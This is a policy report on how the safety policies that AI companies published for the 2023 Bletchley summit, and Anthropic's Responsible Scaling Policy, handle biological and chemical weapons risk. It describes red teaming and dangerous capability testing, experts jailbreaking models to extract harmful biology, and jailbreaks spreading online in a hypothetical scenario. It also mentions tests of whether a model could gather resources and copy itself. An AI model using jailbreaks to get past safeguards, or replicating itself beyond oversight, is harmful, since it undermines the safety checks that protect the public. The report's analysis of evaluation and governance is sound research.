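# Biological and chemical weapons risk in the AI company safety policies requested before the Bletchley summit

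## What did the UK ask AI companies for before Bletchley?

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, asked several leading AI developers to set out their safety policies. The government wanted the policies published before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Seven companies published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 27 October, the day most of those policies appeared, the UK Government also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), guidance surveying practices that a good policy might include.

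The summit's agenda included the danger that an AI model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Ministers had raised this danger on 19 September in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Their only example of the risks the summit would address was the spread of information "which could undermine biosecurity".

### Terms

The government's guidance defined *frontier AI* as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition fits a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which can write essays and code and answer chemistry questions, but not a specialised tool that only predicts the shapes of proteins. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* said that such narrow systems deserved attention too, because nobody could know how general the riskiest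 future systems would be.

*Chem-bio misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI model to help develop, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. Companies usually write about it under the wider heading *CBRN*, which Inflection (2023) spelled out as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A company can promise "CBRN testing" without saying how much of the effort will go to biology or who will do the work.

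The danger a model adds depends on how much it helps a person beyond what they could already get from sources such as textbooks and search engines. This extra help is called *uplift*. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amazon says it considers whether a model raises the likelihood or severity of harm from a malicious actor "compared to access to the internet alone". Uplift is hard to measure, since a model might reveal nothing new and still save a novice a lot of searching.

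In *red teaming*, testers act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model. A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether the model can do a specific thing that would cause serious harm if misused. Developers can set such a test in advance and repeat it on each new model, whereas red teaming depends on the tester's skill, since a biologist will notice a dangerous answer that a software engineer would miss.

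How a company releases a model also matters. OpenAI and most of the others kept their best models on computers they controlled and let customers send queries through an API, a software connection to the model. This lets a company watch for misuse, block users or withdraw the model. Meta had released Llama 2 as an *open-weight model*, which means people can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it themselves. Officials warned in the guidance that a developer cannot recall such a model and that users may be able to remove its safeguards, but they also said open release had significant benefits for safety research.

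### The White House commitments of July 2023

All seven companies had already promised the US government something on this subject. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien (2023) thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. The UK's list, published in the autumn, had the same companies, except that Google responded to the UK through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

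The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In the first, the companies promise internal and external red teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope, drawing on independent experts in the relevant fields. They promise to give "significant attention" to five subjects. The first is "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as the chance that a model will "lower barriers to entry" for people trying to design, develop, obtain or use weapons. The list does not mention nuclear weapons. In the sixth commitment, the companies promise to publish reports on each significant new model, including the results of dangerous capability tests that they can responsibly disclose.

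The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023. The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as the existing frontier. The companies also did not agree on what a biological test should consist of, what result would count as bad, or what they would do if they got one.

The UK's phrase "match or exceed" covered the leading models already on sale, but at least two companies used "frontier" more narrowly in their replies. Meta (2023) tied its promises about protecting unreleased weights to frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments", and Google DeepMind (2023) reserved "frontier" for the next generation of models. A company could therefore describe its plans for frontier AI at length while saying little about the model it was already selling.

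### The letter and its nine areas

The UK began formal talks with companies and other governments on 4 September, according to the UK Parliament statement. Donelan's letter served one of the summit's five objectives, which was to settle what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. The public accounts give no exact day for the letter. The UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, dates the request only to "last month". The earliest dated reply is from Anthropic. According to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), the company had also given its answers in a letter dated 5 October, so it probably had a month at most to write them.

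The letter had no legal force, so a company that ignored Donelan's request risked some embarrassment at the summit but no penalty. The government had set out a deliberately light, "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation in a white paper that March. Even in the guidance, officials cautioned readers not to treat it as "government policy that must be enacted".

Amazon's reply is the best evidence of what the letter contained. Each of its nine main sections opens with a request ("Please describe..."), followed by Amazon's answer. Amazon does not label these requests as the government's, but they almost certainly are, and Google DeepMind also refers to "questions in your letter".

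Some of the questions were demanding. On capability scaling, the government asked for any draft or enacted policies, including the conditions under which a company would consider it unsafe to continue deploying a model or would disclose the risk to governments. This request went further than anything in the July commitments. On testing, the government asked what steps each company took to assess its models' capabilities and their potential for harm "under real world settings (including misuse)". On monitoring, it asked for response times and how each company measured whether its monitoring worked.

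None of the nine questions mentions biological or chemical weapons, although the wording on misuse gave companies a clear opportunity to discuss them. Any company that did so had chosen to, or was carrying the subject over from its July promises. Leaving them out did not mean avoiding a direct question.

The government published its list of the nine areas on a companion page, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023). In brief they are:

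1. Responsible capability scaling: set *risk thresholds*, levels of capability or risk that trigger stated safeguards or a pause, before a model reaches them.
2. Model evaluations and red teaming: test what a model can do and what harm could follow.
3. Model reporting and information sharing: tell governments and users enough about a model to judge it.
4. Security controls, including securing model weights: keep the model from being stolen or leaked.
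5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities: give outsiders a way to report safety and security flaws.
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material: help people recognise content that AI has made or altered.
7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI: study emerging dangers and ways to reduce them.
8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse: block harmful uses after release and watch for new ones.
9. Data input controls and audits: find and remove training data likely to make a model more dangerous.

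Officials said the six areas from evaluations to research came from the July commitments. They added misuse monitoring and data controls, and put responsible capability scaling first, as a framework for managing risk as models improve.

The description of data controls had changed since the letter. The question in Amazon's reply covers "privacy, copyright, and bias, among others" but does not mention dangerous capabilities, so a company that wrote about personal information and copyright had answered the question it was asked.

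Microsoft (2023) and Anthropic counted nine areas in the UK's request, but Google DeepMind wrote that the Secretary of State had asked it about "7 areas". Google DeepMind's own reply covers all nine under eight headings, because it merges vulnerability reporting with misuse monitoring, and then adds a section on "AI for Good". Its cross-references place monitoring in section 5, security in section 6 and watermarking in section 7. Those numbers do not fit the merged headings, but they fit a list of nine in the order that Amazon and Meta followed. The "7" is most likely a slip, or a leftover from an earlier version of the request.

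### Publication and the summit

The company policies and the guidance came out on Friday 27 October. The day before, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech on the risks of AI and announced that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models.

The UK Government listed six companies in that day's press release: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The Independent's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* gave the same six. The government's companion page, also dated 27 October, includes a seventh, Inflection. Inflection seems to have been late, and officials must have added it to the page without changing the date at the top. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, dates Inflection's policy to 30 October. The next day, the eve of the summit, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence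 Research Institute, an AI safety research group, listed all seven companies in his review of the policies, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, posted as So8res (2023).

Archive dates may be unreliable, since AGORA also dates Amazon's reply to 1 October, which looks like a placeholder. But the press release and Soares's post establish Inflection's date to within a few days.

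It is less clear whether the government wrote to anyone else, because it described the recipients only as "several leading AI companies". Mistral AI, a French developer, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, both took part in the summit's session on safety testing, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), but neither appears among the companies with published policies. They may not have received a letter, or may have received one and not answered.

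At Bletchley, 28 governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and the companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Paul Scully, a technology minister, reported the results to Parliament on 9 November. In his statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), he described the government's overview of safety practices and welcomed the seven companies' decision to "respond to this by publishing their own AI Safety Policies".

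The dates do not support that order of events. Anthropic sent its answers on 5 October, three weeks before the guidance came out. AGORA dates Meta's reply to 20 October and OpenAI (2023) to 26 October. The headings suggest the same thing. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all use the phrase "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", where the guidance has "preventing and monitoring model misuse". Three companies would not have chosen the same wording by chance, and the most likely common source is Donelan's letter. However, headings alone cannot date a reply, because Anthropic's web page uses the guidance's titles above answers sent before the guidance came out.

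Scully's version may still be partly true. Officials wrote in the guidance's acknowledgements that they had shared the document with the companies before publication. They did not say when or which version, so some companies may have revised their policies after seeing a draft. Some developers also influenced the guidance, since officials drew part of it from what those developers were already doing.

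## What did the government's guidance say about biological and chemical weapons?

The guidance lists 42 practices across its nine areas. None of the practices' titles mentions weapons, and a typical title is "Implement model input and output filters". The UK Government explains each practice in a few paragraphs, and five passages in these explanations concern weapons or dangerous biological capabilities. Three of the five refer specifically to biology.

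| Area | Practices | References to weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | None |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, as a capability to test for |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | "Biological capabilities", as an example of a dangerous capability |
| Security controls | 8 | None |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | None |
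| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | None |
| Research on risks | 4 | None |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | Filters for requests and answers about building weapons of any kind |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Audits for information about making weapons; advice from biosecurity experts |

A company could therefore address all 42 titles without mentioning biology. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence later used these titles to score the policies.

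Officials described the document as a "potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations". They did not recommend any particular combination of practices, and they warned that some might prove technically infeasible or undesirable. Much of the advice is worded with "could" or "may", so a company that adopted the filters but skipped the data audits would not have departed from the guidance.

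Ten outside bodies commented on drafts, discussed research questions or suggested practices. They were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Alignment Research Center, the British Computer Society, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Future of Life Institute, the RAND Corporation and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both work on biological security. The list includes no public health agency or weapons-control body.

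### The five passages

The clearest reference is in the section on model evaluations, where officials named three dangerous capabilities that a developer could test for: offensive cyber capabilities, deception and manipulation, and help with "developing, designing, acquiring, or using biological, chemical, or radiological weapons". The wording closely follows the July White House commitments, so officials probably took it from there. They added the example of a model that helps users "troubleshoot" their efforts to produce biological weapons. This is useful because someone can learn a procedure from a textbook, but not why their own attempt failed. A test that only checked whether a model could repeat published facts would miss that kind of help.

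The rest of the section applies to all model tests, including those for weapons risks. Officials wanted developers to test models before, during and after training, and to give independent evaluators access before release. For tests involving national security, they suggested a secure setting and officials with the right clearance. They did not say what a biological test should involve or what results should cause concern.

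In the section on information sharing, officials worried that a company might publish so much about how it built a model that others could build a similar one. This could do harm if the model had dangerous capabilities, "for example, biological capabilities or surveillance capabilities". They suggested publishing summary results of dangerous capability tests but withholding the methods used to elicit the dangerous answers.

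That is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. Later company reports have not solved the problem. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, found no model report that met all the standard's criteria.

The other two passages on biology and weapons are in the section on training data. Officials suggested auditing the data for information that might make a model more dangerous, "such as information about weapons manufacturing or terrorism". They also suggested consulting biosecurity experts, since a non-expert might not recognise information that matters for making a biological weapon. The company could then remove what the experts found, or use it to train the model to refuse related requests. Officials noted that a model may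 still work out the removed information from the remaining data.

The passage on filters is the most general. An input filter could block a request for advice on building weapons, and an output filter could stop any instructions the model wrote from reaching the user. Officials wrote this section for models that companies offer through an API, and a developer that has released a model's weights can't use most of the methods in it.

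### What is missing

The guidance mentions chemical weapons once, in its list of capabilities to test, and does not mention nuclear weapons. The accompanying press release mentions neither biological nor chemical weapons.

Officials also used other dangers as examples where a biological one would have been more helpful. To illustrate a risk threshold, they described avoiding the release of a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud". Cyberattacks and fraud happen every day, so a company might be able to compare figures from before and after a release. Biological attacks are far too rare for that, so developers would have needed an example more when writing a threshold for them. Even so, by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, which focused mainly on CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, according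 to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

The section on misuse opens with cyberattacks, disinformation and crime. It gives more detailed examples of phishing, fraud and sexual abuse, but mentions weapons only in the sentences about filters. In the research section, officials encouraged companies to build tools that defend people against harm from AI. Their examples were watermarks and software for detecting AI-generated images of child abuse, with no equivalent for biology. The government took up biological defences itself in October 2026, when it announced a laboratory to work on vaccines, treatments and the early detection of biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the laboratory is backed by £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely in computing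 and access to models.

The day before the guidance came out in 2023, the UK government published a discussion paper with a section on "Dual Use Science risks", meaning risks from research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Officials wrote that existing models had some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments. They judged that the effect on biological and chemical security was still limited, and noted that experts disagreed about how large the risk would become. It was unclear whether the models gave users anything beyond what tools such as web search offered, because studies did not yet control for this.

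Participants in a summit session on 1 November were slightly more definite. According to the UK government's (2023) summary, they thought GPT-4 and similar systems made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons.

The gap most likely exists because officials used the discussion paper to describe particular dangers and the guidance to describe what a company could do about dangers in general. But a company that worked only from the guidance would have found far more about hacking and fraud than about biology.

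### How responsible capability scaling works

The longest procedure in the guidance, *responsible capability scaling*, was meant to have developers decide in advance what to do if a test showed that a model could help with biological weapons. Such a test is of little use without that decision. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted 27 detailed recommendations within the procedure's seven practices.

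Officials wanted developers to start by assessing a model's risks, both before training and before release, since a thief could steal a dangerous model that the company never meant to release. The assessment should cover severe harms even if they are unlikely, which would include a biological attack. It can draw on tests of earlier models, outside experts and audits of the training data. The developer should repeat it if the model later gets new tools or further training.

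Next, the developer sets its risk thresholds. Each threshold links an outcome the company wants to avoid to something the model might be able to do. The company writes down "specific, testable observations" that would show the model had reached that point. Officials said these should be clear enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had crossed the threshold. They admitted that no set of tests was likely to catch every risk reliably, so a company might also have to act on expert forecasts or an unexpected finding. Because a model could improve past a threshold before anyone had prepared for it, they suggested lower "buffer" thresholds that would trigger safeguards early.

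The developer also decides in advance which safeguards each threshold requires, and proceeds with training or release only if they are in place. It then checks the *residual risk*, the risk that remains once the safeguards are working, and adds more safeguards if that risk is still too high. The developer should inform the relevant government authority when a model reaches a threshold, and again before release, once it has checked the residual risk.

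Under the guidance, a company would pause training or reduce access to a model already in use if the promised safeguards were not ready. Officials suggested that the company warn customers beforehand that this could happen. They also proposed that its board approve the whole policy, that named individuals be responsible for the main decisions, and that outsiders check whether the company was following the policy.

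The threshold is the hardest part to write for biology. Strictly speaking, a risk threshold limits the chance of some harm, while a *capability threshold* describes something a model can do. Officials used the term "risk threshold" but tied it to capabilities, so their version has elements of both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that companies have preferred capability thresholds because it is easier to find out what a model can do than to estimate how much harm will follow.

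Anderson-Samways and colleagues also wanted companies to quantify the harm. They found that the maximum risk other industries and regulators would accept for accidents killing at least 1,000 people ranged from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. They also cited an estimate that the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster on this scale, without any help from AI, was already above 1 per cent. A company that acted only when AI doubled the existing risk would therefore be accepting an extra risk of at least 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the most lenient of those limits.

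For this reason the paper recommended absolute limits, with a separate one for biological misuse so that a single figure for "misuse" would not also have to cover hacking. Comparison with other industries is a useful check on what a company calls acceptable, but it is less useful as a test because no evaluation of a model produces a yearly probability of disaster. Someone would have to guess how many people might attempt an attack and how often the model's help would determine whether they succeeded. The paper called its figures tentative and said that a government or industry body should eventually set the standard.

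Companies have mostly kept to describing capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such description that OpenAI adopted later. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. This is much more specific than anything in the guidance, but two biologists could still disagree about whether the same results showed "meaningful" help.

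Some critics objected to letting companies make these judgements at all. In the week of the summit, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy, argued that AI developers might be the worst-placed people to assess the risks of their own products, because all their incentives favoured delaying a proper assessment. In *Figuring on Biggering*, Stilgoe was dismissive of the more dramatic AI risks, but his objection also applies to biological weapons. Officials had partly anticipated it by including outside testing and reports to government, but these were optional, like everything else in the guidance.

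The science ministry, which issued the guidance, has not set its own threshold for these weapons either. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the government had established any thresholds for weapons-related capabilities. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), a minister in the department, replied that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed such risks between them, "including defining thresholds for harm". Narayan did not say whether those departments had defined any.

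### A hypothetical example

The company, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented. The actions are ones that officials listed in the guidance.

A company is about to train a new general-purpose model. Its last model was good at biology, so the company decides in advance not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. It plans a test with two groups of volunteers who have no training in biology. Both groups do planning exercises based on harmless substitutes, one using only the internet and the other using the internet and the model. Biologists mark the answers out of 100 without knowing which group wrote them. The company measures uplift as the difference between the two groups' average scores.

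The company sets its threshold at a difference of 20 points, with a buffer at 10. If the difference reaches 10, the company will bring in outside testers, tighten security and add filters for biology. If it reaches 20, the company will not release the model until safeguards bring the difference back below 10.

Halfway through training, the difference is 4 points. By the end it is 13, so the company informs the government and brings in the outside testers. It gives them plenty of time, a copy of the model without safeguards, and a secure way to *fine-tune* it (train it further on a small set of examples). After fine-tuning, the testers measure a difference of 22 points, which the company's own test had missed. The model is now over the main threshold.

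In 2023 a company might have struggled to find suitable testers, and officials called the market for outside audits "nascent". The government has since done some of this testing through its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led testing, which covered the help AI models give with biology and chemistry.

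The company next guards against theft, because anyone who stole the weights would have the model without its filters. Before letting its staff use the model, it limits which employees can access the weights. It also pauses training of a larger version until the new controls are ready.

It then adds filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and repeats the test. The difference falls to 3 points for ordinary users. But testers who use *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, still score 12 points above the internet-only group. The remaining risk is too high under the company's own rule.

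The company responds by offering two versions. The public one refuses detailed laboratory questions in sensitive areas of biology. The fuller one is open only to people at established universities, companies and non-profits who have passed an identity check, so a vaccine researcher can still use it. When testers use jailbreaks on the public version, the difference is now 6 points, which is low enough for release.

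Biosecurity experts have searched the training data and found documents that the company's engineers had not recognised as dangerous. Deleting these documents does not change the model already trained on them, so the company leaves them out of the data for its next model. It also keeps its filters in case that model can work out the same information.

The company reports its results to the government a second time before release. It first opens the model to a few hundred customers and does not publish the weights. Its public report includes the test scores but not the jailbreaks that worked.

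Some months later, people begin sharing a new jailbreak online. The company notices that several accounts are using it to ask about biological weapons. It suspends the accounts, but the jailbreak keeps spreading, so the company withdraws the model and brings back its predecessor. This takes only a few hours because staff have practised it. The company also reports the incident to the government.

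The company in this example behaves well, but it chose the test and both thresholds itself. If it had set the main threshold at 40 points, with no buffer and no outside testing, it could have released the model straight after training and still cited the guidance to justify doing so.

Reporting was voluntary, so the government could not have relied on hearing about the final incident either. Three years later, ministers were still considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control.

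The government probably could not have enforced this. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked how ministers could delay or prohibit the release of a model that the AI Security Institute judged to pose a serious risk of helping people make CBRN weapons. In a second written answer, Narayan pointed to laws on public procurement and on high-risk chemical and biological incidents, and to the institute's partnerships with AI companies, but did not identify any power to stop a release.

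## How did Anthropic tie bioweapons to its scaling policy?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had an answer to the hardest of the UK's nine questions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) had promised on 19 September to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to stop training if the safeguards fell behind. The policy covered catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse and by models acting on their own. Biological weapons were the first kind of misuse that Anthropic planned to test for. About two weeks later, the company summarised the policy in its response to the UK.

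### The nine pages

Anthropic published the response as nine short web pages, one for each area. Only one page mentions biological weapons, and none mentions chemical weapons.

That page is Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Its example of deliberate misuse is terrorists or state actors using a model to create bioweapons. Anthropic also used bioweapons to explain ASL-2, the second of its *AI Safety Levels*, which covered Claude and the other language models of the time. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for building a bioweapon, but they would be too unreliable to use, or no better than what a search engine could find. This was a candid description of a product already on sale, although the page leaves out the tests behind the judgement.

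Anthropic's page on testing, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, is much vaguer. Its only hint of weapons is the mention of a contract with an unnamed third party to look for misuse "potentially relevant to national security". Anthropic did not disclose the subject, method or results of that work. It said more about other outside tests, such as the Alignment Research Center's work on whether a model could gather resources and copy itself.

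Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* gives its details on biology through a link to a blog post from that summer, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which describes the company's biology tests. The research page adds that a former UK government official was setting up a new team to do more of this work.

In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic proposed that AI developers warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models and share the fixes, as software companies do with security flaws. It was already trying this with other labs. The idea seems to have come at least partly from the biology tests, since the July post describes a similar scheme.

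The other five pages would have told the government almost nothing about weapons:

- Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes automated classifiers that flag harmful content, and staff who review the difficult cases. The same system would presumably catch a request about weapons. The government had asked for response times, and Anthropic gave none.
- Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* covers only how long the company keeps customers' conversations and related records. Removing dangerous material from training data does not come up, but the UK's letter had not asked about that either.
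- Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* runs to a few sentences and refers readers to a blog post. This is probably Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, which recommends two-party controls, so that nobody can reach a model's weights alone.
- Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* promises a model card, a public summary of a model's abilities and limits, with every future release.
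- Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material* deals with watermarks and misinformation.

### The 2023 biology tests

Over six months in 2023, Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of one of its models. The experts first worked out which information would be dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how often the model would have to be right. A single alarming answer is rarely enough, because an attacker usually needs many accurate pieces of information. The experts then learned to jailbreak the model through a private interface that lacked the monitoring tools Anthropic used on its public versions. Anthropic also turned some of the experts' knowledge into tests it could score and repeat.

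The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was rare in most of the areas Anthropic studied, but not in all, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone and help with tasks the attacker would otherwise fail. It thought both effects were probably small but growing fairly fast, and that the danger could become real within two or three years.

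A simple change in training made the model less likely to give harmful answers, and filters made it harder to collect the long chain of information an attacker would need. Anthropic had already added both to its public model.

Anthropic withheld the details as "highly sensitive". It published no scores, and did not name the experts or the areas where the model did best. It still wanted to run an experiment comparing the model with a search engine, so its claim about uplift seems to have rested mainly on expert judgement. The company was briefing government and other labs on the details, so officials may have known much more than the public.

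### What ASL-3 meant

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels US laboratories follow when handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as one that only plays chess. Version 1.0 of the policy defined the levels up to ASL-3, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

A model reached ASL-3 for misuse if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as an event that might kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic measured this increase against a baseline of sources other than AI. It excluded rival language models from the baseline because otherwise each company could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's.

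The definition also covered anything the model could do after further work costing less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. Someone who stole the weights could spend less than that to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. A model could therefore be at ASL-3 even if the public version refused every question about weapons.

The definition gives no numerical threshold for biology, although the policy gives one for models acting on their own. For that risk, Anthropic listed five sample tasks. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. For biology, Anthropic planned to work with experts to identify the most likely kinds of attack, then the abilities that would make each one much more dangerous, and finally tests for those abilities. It was not yet publishing any of this work, and it admitted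 to disagreements at every stage.

The most important threshold for biological weapons depended on the word "substantially", which falls short of the "specific, testable observations" that the UK guidance recommended a month later. Anderson-Samways and colleagues, who compared the policy with the guidance, also thought Anthropic's current risk thresholds were probably too high.

### When Anthropic would test and when it would pause

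Anthropic promised to test a model each time its *effective compute* grew fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any advances in technique. Anthropic also wanted its tests to give early warning, with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should give a warning from 100 units onward. If Anthropic tests the model at 90 units, it will find nothing, but the next test, at 360 units, will give the warning well before the model reaches 600.

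Anthropic would then check whether it had the security that ASL-3 required. Non-state attackers, such as criminals and terrorists, had to be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and a state should be able to steal them only at significant expense. If this security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and examine the test result. If the test had proved too cautious, Anthropic could rewrite it. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

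Anthropic required a second set of safeguards for any use of the model, even inside the company. World-class experts would spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject trying to get information that would significantly help with a catastrophic attack, and the model would pass only if they failed. This time the model's safeguards stayed on, because the test was meant to show whether the system was safe to use. Anthropic might also compare people of similar skill working with and without the model. It conceded that a model with freely downloadable weights might never pass.

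Anthropic also made several smaller promises. It would run classifiers to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, keep records for at least 30 days, fix newly discovered jailbreaks promptly, and arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. It might also give vetted researchers access to risky abilities that had a good use, such as biology for cancer research.

The policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions, after consulting governments. In other circumstances, it could change the policy with its board's approval.

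### Switching on ASL-3

In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one unnamed subject, it did not design the tests around the sixfold buffer because it could not confidently predict one. The company thought the lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

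Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. Its policy required the higher level unless a model was clearly below the threshold. The red-teaming post had warned 22 months earlier of a danger in two or three years.

The new filters check questions and answers as the model runs and block a narrow range of information about CBRN weapons. Anthropic aimed them at long, connected pieces of help and at *universal jailbreaks*, which get past a model's safeguards consistently, rather than at single facts that anyone can look up. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, these limits give the company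 time to notice a theft.

Some of the smaller promises from 2023 also took effect. For example, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* gives outsiders a form for submitting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

The security measures attracted more criticism than the filters. On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A later critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that the policy still promised protection against corporate espionage teams. On the critic's reading, these included teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing power. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought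 the company was well protected even against staff at partner firms who could physically reach the machines, but outsiders cannot verify this without seeing the controls.

### Why the tests stopped giving clear answers

Anthropic made its decision about Opus 4 partly because the model did too well on the biology tests. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one test that asks for help with problems in virology experiments. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on this test to comfortably beating them, even though the experts had answered questions in their own specialities.

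Anthropic also ran controlled trials, because a high exam score does not show that a novice could use the answers. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans. The groups using Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

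The next step was to test whether Claude helped people with laboratory work. Anthropic had tried this in 2024 with eight participants and basic, harmless procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for Claude to improve the results.

Anthropic's written tests could no longer show that a model was safe, and its laboratory test was too small and too easy to show that one was dangerous. The obvious remedy was a larger laboratory study, which the company was helping to pay for through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Until better results were available, Anthropic had to judge its models' risk under a policy that had assumed the tests would give usable warnings.

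### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for these weapons:

| Threshold | Who the model would help | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Catastrophic damage |
| Novel weapons | More capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

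Both thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. Radiological and nuclear weapons, which were part of the 2023 policy, no longer have a threshold.

The larger change was to the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For non-novel weapons, it promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as those of ASL-3 and expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. For novel weapons, it promises ASL-3 safeguards across a wider range of uses, but its recommendation for the industry would probably require much stronger security against theft. Anthropic does not promise to pause if it can't reach that level of security alone.

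Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if it paused while other developers carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also wrote that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of using fixed levels, and promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

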